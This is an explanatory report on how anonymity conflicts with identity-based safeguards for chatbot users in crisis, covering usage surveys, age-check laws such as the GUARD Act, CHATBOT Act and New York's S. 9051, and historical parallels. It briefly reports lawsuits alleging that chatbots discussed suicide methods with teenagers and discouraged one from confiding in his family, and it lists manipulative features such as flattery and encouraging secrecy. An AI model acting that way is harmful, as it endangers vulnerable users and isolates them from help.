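# Anonymity and Identity-Based Safeguards in Sensitive Conversations with AI Chatbots

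## Who confides in chatbots, and what a service can know about them

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that converse in ordinary language. Most people use them to look things up, write or study. Many also bring them matters they would hesitate to raise with a doctor or a parent, such as suicidal thoughts, abuse, sexuality and drug use. They can often do so without giving a name.

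That freedom interferes with some protections. A company cannot keep children out of an adult service if it does not know its users' ages, and it cannot send an ambulance to someone if it does not know where they are. An identity-based safeguard is a protection that works only if the service knows some fact about the user. "Identity" here means a set of separate facts (age, a way to reach the person, location, legal name), and a service can know any one of them without the others.

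### How many people, and which ones

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups overlap, so the percentages cannot be added to get a total.

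The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* estimated that about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal intent, based on ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. By December 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item citing Bloomberg. If the share is still 0.15%, about 1.8 million people a week now show such signs.

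The 1.8 million estimate relies on a share that is more than a year old, and OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed. The company also said that a detector that catches a useful fraction of dangerous conversations will wrongly flag some people. When a condition is this rare, even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The 0.15% could also be too low, because it covers only explicit indicators and leaves out people who only hint. The 1.8 million is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate for one company's product in one week.

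Surveys include a much wider group, most of them nowhere near a crisis. The research organisation RAND surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. According to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. RAND estimates that this is about 8.2 million people. Almost the same share, 19.8%, had received counselling from a mental health professional. Of those who had asked a chatbot for help, 63% had told nobody about it.

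Younger children also confide in chatbots. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, found that 58% of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot, although most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. Among children of all ages surveyed who used AI, 57% had asked it about their health or body and 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. The survey's definition of AI included search engines' AI summaries, so some of the health questions will have been typed into a search engine rather than a chatbot. When asked whom they would turn to first about their health or body, 73% of the children chose an adult and 12% chose a chatbot. Among daily AI users, 27% chose a chatbot.

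The children who seek comfort from chatbots also seem to be worse off than their classmates. The Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, surveyed more than 5,500 students and found that those who used AI when in emotional distress reported poorer mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the sample came from 21 schools and districts enrolled with the charity, so it does not represent the country. The charity's head of research told NPR, in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), that the data don't show whether chatbots make students worse or students in distress seek out chatbots. Either way, the students confiding in chatbots include many of those whom crisis safeguards are meant for.

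Estimates for adults depend on the question asked. The health-policy research group KFF (2026) found that 16% of US adults had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) asked about emotional support instead and put the figure at one in ten. Use was higher among adults under 30, at 28% in the KFF poll and one in five in Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). KFF also found that 30% of adults without health insurance had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults, which suggests that some people would get no help without a chatbot.

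Embarrassing subjects extend beyond mental health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 18% use chatbots to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about.

### Degrees of anonymity

Chatbot use is strictly anonymous when the service holds nothing that links a conversation to a particular person. It is pseudonymous when the service can recognise a returning user by a stable account or label but cannot tie that user to a legal name. Most use falls between the two or is more identifiable than pseudonymous use.

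ChatGPT allows chats without a login, but the company's server still receives the user's IP address, the number it uses to send the reply. An IP address usually reveals the internet provider and the rough area, and the provider can often match it to a subscriber. The browser also sends details of the device and its settings, and a cookie (a small stored file) can let the service recognise the same browser next week. A logged-out chat is therefore strictly anonymous only if the company discards these traces or the user has hidden them, though it will feel anonymous to most users either way.

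An account with an email address gives the service a stable label for the user and a way to contact them. Use is pseudonymous if the address does not contain the person's name, though many addresses do. More importantly, the account collects the person's conversations in one place. A company can learn little from a single question about antidepressants, but a year of conversations under one label can form a detailed record of someone's private life.

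Paying usually involves giving a legal name, because a card belongs to a named person with a billing address. Even if the chatbot company stores only part of the card details, the payment processor or bank holds the rest. Only a minority of users pay: over 100 million, or roughly one in twelve, according to the December figures in DoNews.

A service learns the most about who a user is by verifying their identity. The user shows an official document, and the service or its contractor can then attach a name and date of birth to the account and everything in it. An age check, meaning any method of establishing a user's age or age range, can require less information, and some methods don't use a name.

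At the other end, the user runs the model on their own computer. Several companies publish their model files for anyone to download, and a downloaded model can work without the text leaving the machine. This use is fully anonymous as long as the software around the model sends nothing back. It also means that no company can notice a crisis or enforce an age limit. The model has whatever caution its developer trained into it, but the user can switch to a less cautious one.

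Any of these arrangements can involve more than one company. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, point out that developers also supply their models to other companies, which build their own products on them. The developer may then see only the text that the other company sends, while that company's app holds the user's account. A rule that "the service" must know a user's age therefore has to specify whether it means the developer or the company that runs the app.

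The conversation itself can also identify a user, so someone who is logged out can tell the company more than a subscriber who asks for recipes. People paste in emails and ask for help with letters, which often include names. KFF found that 41% of adults who had used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes, which commonly include a name and date of birth.

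In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) gave ten computer science students a replica of ChatGPT and ordinary tasks, such as drafting emails and summarising text. The material contained names, addresses and social security numbers, but the students did not know that the study concerned privacy. At first they concentrated on the task and paid little attention to the sensitive details. They became more careful in a second session, when a panel intercepted each message that contained such details and offered to remove or disguise them. The study cannot show how people treat their own secrets, because the sample was small and the data were invented, but it does show how easily people include identifying details in a request, even when they know how computers work.

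Reviewing earlier research, Hadi Nezhad and colleagues list a sense of anonymity and a chatbot's non-judgemental manner among the things that encourage people to disclose. People can feel anonymous when they are not, but many users are aware of privacy risks. In the KFF poll, 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, as were 65% of those who had entered such information. Among the children in the Common Sense Media survey, 71% knew that chatbots might use what they type for training.

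Many of these people have, and seem to value, privacy from those around them. The 63% in the RAND survey who told nobody were keeping their chats from parents and friends, and they may never have thought about what the company stored. Some young people also like not having to fear that a wrong word will bring the police, according to an interviewee in MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*. Privacy from the people around them is separate from privacy from the company. A company can know a teenager's email address without the family learning about the chats, and an alert to a parent reveals them even if the company never learns anyone's name.

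### What each safeguard needs to know

Different safeguards have quite different requirements, but people debating identification often treat it as a single step that makes every protection possible.

| Safeguard | The least the service must know | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis-line referral inside the chat | Nothing about the person | The conversation alone |
| Passing a distressed user to a more careful model | Nothing about the person | The conversation alone |
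| Age limit | One fact: over or under 18 | An age check with no name attached |
| Noticing a repeated crisis | That the same person has come back | An account under any label, with its history |
| Crisis follow-up (contact after a suicidal crisis, to see how the person is and offer help) | A way to reach the person | An email address or phone number |
| Alert to a trusted contact | Whom the user has chosen, and how to reach them | Details that the user enters |
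| Parental alert | Which parent goes with which child | Linked accounts |
| Active rescue (sending emergency services, with or without the person's consent) | Where the person is now | The device's location, or an address the user gives |
| Warning police of a threat to others | Who or where the threatening person is, or whom they threaten | Account records, or the conversation |
| Keeping out a banned user | A stable identifier that is hard to replace | A phone number, payment card or document |

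No row strictly requires a legal name, though a name would make some of them easier. The top two rows require no information about who the user is, and companies already use both. Crisis lines differ by country, but a service can list several without locating the user. One reply that Saltz and Leibowicz reproduce listed numbers for the United States, Canada and Britain, along with an international directory. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it was starting to route conversations with signs of acute distress to its more careful reasoning models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The same announcement covered plans to let users add trusted contacts, which requires the service to hold a second person's details.

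Safety and anonymity first conflict over whether a chatbot should remember a user between sessions. Saltz and Leibowicz sort the evidence a chatbot might use by scope: a single message, a whole conversation, several sessions, the account, and signals from outside. A logged-out chat provides only the narrowest kinds. Past behaviour, especially an earlier attempt or self-harm, is the strongest predictor of suicide, but most AI systems have no access to it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes research on this gap, aimed at ensuring that a model still responds appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that memory can also sustain delusions across conversations and deepen a user's dependence.

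Active rescue requires the most sensitive fact in the table, the user's exact location. An IP address is rarely enough, since it tends to identify only a town or region. In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that referred self-harm cases to the police. Companies could therefore collect exact locations for a purpose they do not yet pursue.

The facts in the middle column are only as reliable as the proof behind them. A twelve-year-old can type a false year of birth, a user in crisis can give an email address that doesn't work, and an adult who asks to be linked to a child's account may not be the parent. Checking these facts tends to require additional information. A document that confirms a birth year, for example, also reveals the user's name. Much of the dispute over safeguards is about this extra information and whether users can prove one fact without revealing others.

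### Three positions

One camp wants services to check users' age, and in some cases their identity, arguing that a company cannot protect people it knows nothing about. Another defends anonymous use, arguing that people in trouble may stay silent if they must first say who they are. A third would rely on protective defaults, which apply either to every user or to every user who has not shown that they are an adult. Most people would then not have to provide any information about themselves.

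The camps in this debate disagree partly about values, but much of their disagreement is about facts. They dispute how many people, if any, avoid seeking help because they could be identified, whether a company can recognise a user in danger reliably enough to act, and whether contact after a crisis helps. They also dispute how often age checks are wrong and whether people can prove their age without revealing anything else. The answers could change people's positions. If identification deterred almost nobody, the case for anonymity would be much weaker, and if crisis follow-up helped very few people, it would be hard to justify collecting everyone's phone number to offer it. The law also limits the options, since some statutes require services to learn a user's age while privacy rules restrict what they may collect and keep.

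## The case for checking age and identity

Bereaved parents have led the campaign for age checks on chatbots. Common Sense Media, which runs surveys and lobbies on children's safety, supports the campaign, as do New York's attorney general and US senators from both parties. Most of these advocates want companies to know users' ages, but few ask for names.

### The deaths behind the laws

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, and in November Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms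 they did not disclose. Because *Garcia v. Character Technologies* never reached trial, no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death. The New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* mentioned the settlements in announcing the first committee vote on what is now New York's chatbot law.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco that August, his parents allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They asked the court to order age verification for every ChatGPT user, parental consent for minors, and alerts to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that its terms barred under-18s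 from using the product without a parent's consent.

Many other families have since sued. By December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of them, concerning Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, is among three that the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed in October. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that it was still an open question that month whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible for such deaths.

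Lawmakers cite these deaths. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law in the State Assembly, said legislators had to regulate chatbots to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Garcia and Adam's father testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes a Colorado mother, Cynthia Montoya, whose daughter Juliana started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

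The complaints give one side's account, and individual cases cannot show how often chatbots contribute to a death. Among more than a billion users, some will die by suicide whatever a chatbot tells them. Supporters of age checks don't need to know the rate, because they claim that a company should not let its chatbot have certain conversations with any child. The chats that families quote in their complaints are evidence that such conversations have happened.

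### Why the argument leads to age checks

A company can treat children differently from adults only if it can tell them apart. According to Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy*, Garcia told senators that Character.AI should not be rated 12+ in the app store and that "proper age verification" to keep out under-18s would save many lives. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told the same hearing that no one below a certain age should have access to AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner.

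Strictly, age verification means checking age against an authoritative record, such as an identity document. Politicians often use the phrase for any age check, including age estimation and age signals. Age estimation judges a person's age from their body, usually from a photograph of the face. Age signals are age ranges that a phone's operating system or app store passes to an app.

Most services have simply asked users how old they are. The main American law on children's data, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, restricts what a company may collect from under-13s without a parent's consent. The restriction applies to a general-audience service only if the company has "actual knowledge" that the user is a child. Transformer explains that companies may therefore take a ticked box at face value. The rule also gives them a reason not to check further, because learning that a user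 is 11 creates duties they would not otherwise have. The Common Sense Media survey found that many children under 13 use chatbots anyway. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case similarly relies on terms that required parental consent, though nothing stopped a 16-year-old from signing up without it.

The Raine case also shows a weakness in the argument. According to the complaint, OpenAI's own systems flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm. If that is right, the company could have responded to the danger without knowing his age. An age limit would not have helped Zane Shamblin, who died at 23 and whose parents are also suing OpenAI. Age checks are essential for rules that apply only to children, such as a ban on romantic role-play with minors, but they matter much less for crisis protections, which adults need too.

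Supporters also argue that age checks are ordinary elsewhere. Senator Marsha Blackburn reminded the September hearing that shops may not sell children alcohol, tobacco or firearms, and that a strip club operator who let them in would go to jail. Blackburn called the virtual world "the Wild West" by comparison. Transformer answers that a bouncer who looks at someone's ID does not keep a copy. That is a fair point about bars, but some physical checks do leave a record. American pharmacies must inspect a photo ID and log the buyer's name before selling cold medicines that contain pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of illegal methamphetamine. The comparison shows that society accepts age checks, and sometimes identity checks, for dangerous goods. It does not settle whether chatbot conversations are similar enough to those goods to justify checks, or how much of a record a check should create.

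The last step in the argument concerns profit. Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican behind the federal GUARD Act, wrote after a committee vote that "no amount of profit justifies the DESTRUCTION of our children", as quoted in eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children*. The underlying argument is that companies owe users a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. A company that designs a product to win users' confidence, and earns more the longer they stay, can foresee that some of them will be lonely or distressed children. On this view, it should have to find out who its users are before it profits from them.

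Some companies already check users' ages. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, requires age checks for chat and puts under-16s in accounts with protective defaults, according to its spokesperson in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). The company was responding to a Senate hearing about the sexual exploitation of children on its platform, so the checks had not satisfied its critics. Roblox's example suggests that a large service can require age checks without losing all its users.

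These arguments support checking age much more than checking identity. The duty of care could extend to the parental alerts the Raines asked for, but even those don't require a legal name.

### The federal bills

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would ban AI companions for minors. As introduced in October 2025, it would also have required every user of any chatbot to open an account and prove their age. The Senate Judiciary Committee narrowed the bill, and the version reported in May 2026 applies these requirements only to AI companions.

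Under the committee's version, a company would have to freeze every existing companion account on the day the law took effect, and unfreeze it only after the user proved they were an adult. New users would also have to prove they were adults, and companies would have to repeat the check periodically. A typed birth date would not be enough on its own. Acceptable proof would include an identity document, or age information from a bank, operating system or app store that has checked such a document. The bill also allows any other commercially reasonable method of determining whether someone is an adult, which may leave room for face scans. Each violation would carry a civil penalty of up to $250,000, compared with $100,000 in the original bill.

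The bill requires the company to find out whether a user is 18 or over, which a bank or phone maker could confirm without the company seeing an identity document. The bill also requires an account, so an adult could remain pseudonymous to the company but could no longer use a companion chatbot without logging in.

The scope of the narrower version is unclear. It defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and either shows persistent signs of attachment, engages with the user's emotional disclosures, or presents a lasting persona as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. Character.AI's characters plainly qualify. A general assistant such as ChatGPT might qualify when a teenager confides in it every night, though its maker could argue that it offers information rather than a relationship. If courts accepted that argument,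 the bill's ban would not cover ChatGPT, the product Adam Raine used. A separate part of the bill would still fine companies up to $250,000 if they knowingly or recklessly offered any chatbot that induces minors to attempt suicide.

The committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026 while bereaved parents watched, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by the senator's office. The bill went to the full Senate on 11 May and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Senators added a different online-safety measure to the annual defence bill. Mollenkamp describes that measure as expanding the right of child abuse victims to sue platforms.

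A second Senate bill relies on parents more than on age checks. The CHATBOT Act, sponsored by Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz, would require companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents oversee and control their children's use. It advanced on another unanimous vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* reports that companies would have to require a family account for any user they know is under 13. Teenagers could have separate accounts, but with the most protective settings locked in, according to a summary from the Senate Commerce Committee (2026). A parent would still have to consent before a teenager could open one.

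This bill depends on knowing which adult is a given child's parent, which reveals more than age does. According to the summary, parents would also get tools to monitor a child's chatbot use, so a teenager who has told nobody at home about their distress might lose that privacy. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that the bill imposes a single approach to parenting. However, the duties eWeek describes begin when a company knows a user's age, so the bill puts less pressure on companies to check every adult than the GUARD Act does.

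The two bills are part of a larger dispute between the House and Senate. In August 2026 a Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals that conflict with a package that the House had already passed and that some senators call "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

### New York's law

States have moved faster than Congress. Legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's bill on 28 October. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse compares it with California's new laws, which put more weight on how companies design and test their products.

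The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers almost any chatbot that holds a continuing conversation, with exceptions for narrow tools such as customer-service bots. It lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature, including claiming to be human or to have feelings, implying a personal relationship with the user, using flattery, encouraging secrecy, and promoting suicide or drug abuse. A company may offer these features only to users it has determined, by an approved method, are not minors. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation.

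The attorney general, Letitia James, who helped write the bill, may issue detailed rules on age checks. If no such rules are in force, the statute's own requirements apply. A company may take a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one way to prove age, and at least one must either work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the company.

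The "either" weakens that protection because a company could comply without guaranteeing that users are anonymous to everyone. It could use a face scan, which needs no ID but gives someone an image of the user's face. It could also send users to an outside contractor that inspects their documents and reports only that they are adults, so the contractor would learn their names but the company would not. Whichever method a company uses, it must delete the information immediately after the attempt to verify age and use it for nothing else, unless another law requires it to keep the data. That is stricter than the GUARD Act, which would let companies keep age data for as long as they reasonably need it to comply.

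A company again needs to know whether the user is under 18. If it wants to limit age checks to New York, it also needs the user's rough location, because the law exempts users physically outside the state. It could avoid the checks by removing the listed features for everyone, but few companies are likely to want a chatbot that never gives adults opinions or compliments.

One clause could make it harder to protect minors in a crisis. When the user is a minor, the law treats it as unsafe for a chatbot to use information about their health or personal life from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before, and it makes no exception for safety. Hochul presented this as a way to stop chatbots from keeping sensitive information about children, but a chatbot might need that information to respond carefully to a teenager who described self-harm last week.

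Lawyers also disagree about what a company must know. The law defines a protected minor as someone the company actually knows is under 18, and the Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objects that a duty to check ages contradicts this definition. The law firm Fox Rothschild concludes that the law effectively shifts the burden of checking onto companies. This seems right, since a company must have used an approved method even if it does not know that a particular user is a child. Many other states' companion laws protect minors only if the company knows, or has reason to believe, that they are under 18.

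### Australia, Britain and the European Union

Australia's codes, which took effect in March 2026, focus on what a chatbot can produce. If a chatbot could give children sexual material, or content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, the company must prevent this, in many cases by checking age before allowing access. A company needs to know whether a user is an adult only if its chatbot can produce such material.

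Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that allow pornography or content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders to use "highly effective" age checks to establish whether users are over 18. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social networks, search engines and pornography sites, so a chatbot falls within it if, for example, it searches the web or lets users share what it produces. The original Act largely did not cover private conversations with chatbots that do neither. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

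Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. It covers services that spread users' content to the public, so it can apply more easily to a chatbot built into a social network than to a stand-alone one. Platforms do not have to process additional personal data to find out whether a user is a minor, so regulators can require a safer product for children without requiring platforms to check every user's age. However, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines recommend age verification for services such as pornography and gambling.

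### The burden on adults

A company cannot identify the children among its users without also checking the adults, which is the most common complaint about these laws. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology industry group, told senators that the GUARD Act would force companies to collect sensitive data that criminals could steal, Roll Call reported. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Transformer that every form of age verification invades privacy. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that legislators are copying ineffective ideas from social media and would do better to promote parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Document checks can also exclude people. Transformer cites an estimate that 2.6 million Americans have no government ID.

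Supporters reply that the burden can be small. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called for "privacy-protective age assurance" in a statement published by the New York State Senate. An adult need not show a document to the chatbot company if a phone maker has already established their age, and New York makes companies delete what they collect. Supporters can also point to the Supreme Court, which in 2025 let Texas require age checks on pornography sites despite the burden on adults. They judge the risk that a child might die to be more serious than an adult's loss of a few minutes and some privacy.

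That reply is persuasive for an adult who wants an entertaining companion and doesn't mind proving their age, but less so for one who wants to talk about an abusive partner and fears leaving any trace. Deletion rules limit what happens to a scan or document after the age check, but they don't cover the conversation. Under the GUARD Act, that adult's disclosures to a companion would have to be tied to an account, however little the company learned about their age.

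## The case for anonymous use

When civil-liberties groups oppose age checks, they have in mind users such as an adult who wants to talk about an abusive partner. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that no form of age verification is safe. The advocacy group LGBT Tech and the Open Technology Institute at the think tank New America worry most about young people who have nobody else to ask.

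### From an age check to a record

A law that restricts only children still makes every adult prove that they are not a child. EFF goes further, claiming that a system must find out and record who someone is to verify their age, so any chat could be linked to a verified identity. That isn't always true, since an age signal from a phone need not include a name. EFF's point about the GUARD Act's periodic checks is stronger, because they would make companies either store each person's proof of age or repeatedly ask for it.

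The danger grows when a company or its contractor holds proof of a user's identity as well as the conversation. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the CHAT Act* describes a leak of intimate conversations involving 400,000 users of two AI companion apps. The leak included no identity documents, but it might have if the law had required the apps to store them. A stranger can do little with an unnamed confession unless the text reveals who wrote it, but a blackmailer or an ex-husband in a custody dispute could use one with a name attached.

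Courts and police can also demand records. *To Read This, Please Upload Photo ID* (Arroyo, 2026) warns that police requests can lead verification firms to keep documents they would normally delete. The law can change after someone has confided in a chatbot. In 2021, an American who asked about ending a pregnancy may have lived in a state where abortion was legal then but a crime for a doctor to provide a year later.

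### The people with most to fear

EFF lists activists, trans people, undocumented immigrants and survivors of abuse among those who avoid services that demand identification. An undocumented immigrant may have no American document, and may fear that immigration officers will obtain the records. A trans person's documents may show a former name. A survivor may share a phone or bank card with the abuser, who could see the confirmation email or the charge.

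These people may also have few other places to ask. A survivor's doctor may treat the whole family, and an undocumented worker may not trust a public clinic. EFF says the GUARD Act would cut such groups off from public AI tools entirely, but it gives no figures for how many people would stay away. It was also describing the original bill, which covered every chatbot. Under the narrower bill, they could still ask a general assistant, unless courts classed it as a companion.

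In the Brookings Institution podcast *How should we approach chatbots’ mental health and privacy concerns?* (Stewart, Saubestre and Gardner, 2026), Shae Gardner of LGBT Tech says she was 15 when she first typed "is it okay to be gay" into a web browser, because asking a person felt more dangerous. Today, she says, she would probably ask a chatbot. Sydney Saubestre of the Open Technology Institute, who used to work with young people who had experienced commercial sexual exploitation, objects that the debate assumes children have adults they can turn to, when many of those she worked with did not.

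Gardner now thinks that her search was probably not anonymous. She asked because she believed it was, or at least less risky than asking someone she knew. A company could encourage the same belief while logging everything, so defenders of anonymity have to ask companies not to keep a record, as well as not to require a login.

*Think of the Children* (Karanicolas, Mitra and Oishee, 2026), a Dalhousie University report on age verification, advises lawmakers to protect anonymity partly because it encourages people to seek help, especially young people and marginalised groups.

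### When the parent is the threat

Linking a teenager's account to a parent's can put the teenager in danger. According to Mullin, writing for EFF, the CHATBOT Act's family accounts would give parents a full record of a teenager's conversations, tools to analyse those conversations, and an alert if the teenager tried to get around the controls.

A 16-year-old whose father hits her would need a parent's permission before she could ask a chatbot what to do. If her father had chosen a family account, he could read the question. If she tried to switch off the monitoring, he would learn from the alert that she had something to hide. Hostile parents could throw a gay teenager out of the house over a chat about a crush. Mullin also mentions family disputes, in which someone else might gain access to the archive.

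Such homes are too common to ignore. In federal child-protection figures, most people who abuse or neglect a child are consistently the child's parents, partly because the agencies mainly investigate caregivers. But those figures don't measure how many distressed teenagers an alert would endanger. Most parents who learn that their child is suicidal will try to help, and Adam Raine's parents went to court to ask for that kind of warning.

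America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* notes that some parents want to hear only about self-harm or something similarly serious. An alert limited to these cases could leave out the transcript, so a parent would learn that a child was in danger but not that the child was gay. It would still go to the wrong person when the parent was the reason for the crisis. A school counsellor who suspects a father can call child protection instead, but an automatic alert can go only to the address on the account. Letting teenagers choose the contact, such as an aunt or a teacher, would avoid much of this problem, though some would choose nobody.

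Ambrose prefers parental controls to bans because families differ in how they treat technology and in what their children need. This is a good argument against a single rule for all parents, but it is weaker when a child's interests conflict with those of the parent who controls the settings.

### Helplines and HIV tests

People confided anonymously in strangers long before chatbots. Chad Varah, a London vicar, founded the Samaritans in 1953 as a telephone service for people considering suicide. Attempted suicide was a crime in England and Wales until 1961, so a caller who described an attempt was admitting an offence. The Samaritans still let callers withhold their names, reasoning that people speak more openly when they trust the conversation will stay private.

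Other helplines have different rules on seeking outside help without consent. Childline, a British service for children that opened in 1986, does not require a name either, but its counsellors may seek outside help without the child's agreement if they believe a life is at risk. Trans Lifeline, an American service run by trans people, has long refused to call emergency services without the caller's consent, because many trans people fear the police and involuntary hospital treatment.

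HIV testing offers a closer parallel to the dispute over records. When a blood test became available in 1985, American health authorities opened public test sites, many of which let visitors collect their results with a number instead of a name. Sex between men was then a crime in about half the states, and people could lose a job or health insurance over a positive result. Health officials feared that the people most likely to be infected would stay away if anyone could trace a result to them.

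Clinics distinguished anonymous testing from confidential testing, in which staff know the patient's name and promise to protect it. Anonymous testing protected people even if a clinic broke its promises, because the clinic had no name to disclose. A chatbot company's privacy policy offers at best something like the protection of confidential testing.

The later history is less helpful to EFF's side. Once effective drug combinations arrived in 1996, health departments had much more to offer people who tested positive, and officials came to think names were worth collecting because they made it easier to get people into treatment. By 2008 every state collected the names of people who tested positive in confidential testing, though many kept anonymous sites open. The same reasoning would favour identifying chatbot users if contacting them after a crisis turned out to save lives, while keeping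 an anonymous option for those who would otherwise stay away.

The comparison with helplines also has a weakness. A helpline caller reaches a trained person who can judge how serious the danger is and gently ask for an address, while a chatbot user gets an automated reply from a company that may profit from keeping them talking.

### Anonymous speech and the Constitution

In the United States, the First Amendment gives part of this argument legal force. It restricts governments, so it could stop a state from requiring age checks but not a company from choosing to run them.

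The Supreme Court has protected anonymous speakers for decades. In *Talley v. California* (1960), it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that required handbills to carry the names and addresses of the people responsible for them. Police had arrested Manuel Talley for distributing leaflets that urged a boycott of businesses that discriminated in hiring. Justice Hugo Black wrote that persecuted groups had at times been able to criticise oppression "either anonymously or not at all". In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court ruled for Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 over unsigned leaflets opposing a school tax.

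Talley and McIntyre were publishing political opinions, but someone who asks a chatbot about self-harm isn't publishing anything. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) may be a better precedent. Congress had told the Post Office to hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court struck the law down because people would hesitate to put their names to such a request. In that case, though, readers had to identify themselves to the government, while an age check usually gives the user's information to a company.

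Whether a court upholds an age-check law depends heavily on the level of scrutiny it applies. Judges typically apply strict scrutiny to laws that regulate speech because of its subject or message, and intermediate scrutiny to laws that regulate features such as its time or place (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Under strict scrutiny, the government must have a compelling interest and choose the least restrictive way of serving it, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest and a law that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

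In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites, with six justices applying intermediate scrutiny. They reasoned that a state may keep minors from sexual material that is obscene for them, and that checking age is an ordinary way to do so. On this view, the law burdens adults' speech only incidentally, and Texas did not have to find the least restrictive method. Justice Elena Kagan and two others dissented, arguing for strict scrutiny because the law singled out speech by its content. Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* also criticises the ruling as a departure from the Court's earlier internet cases.

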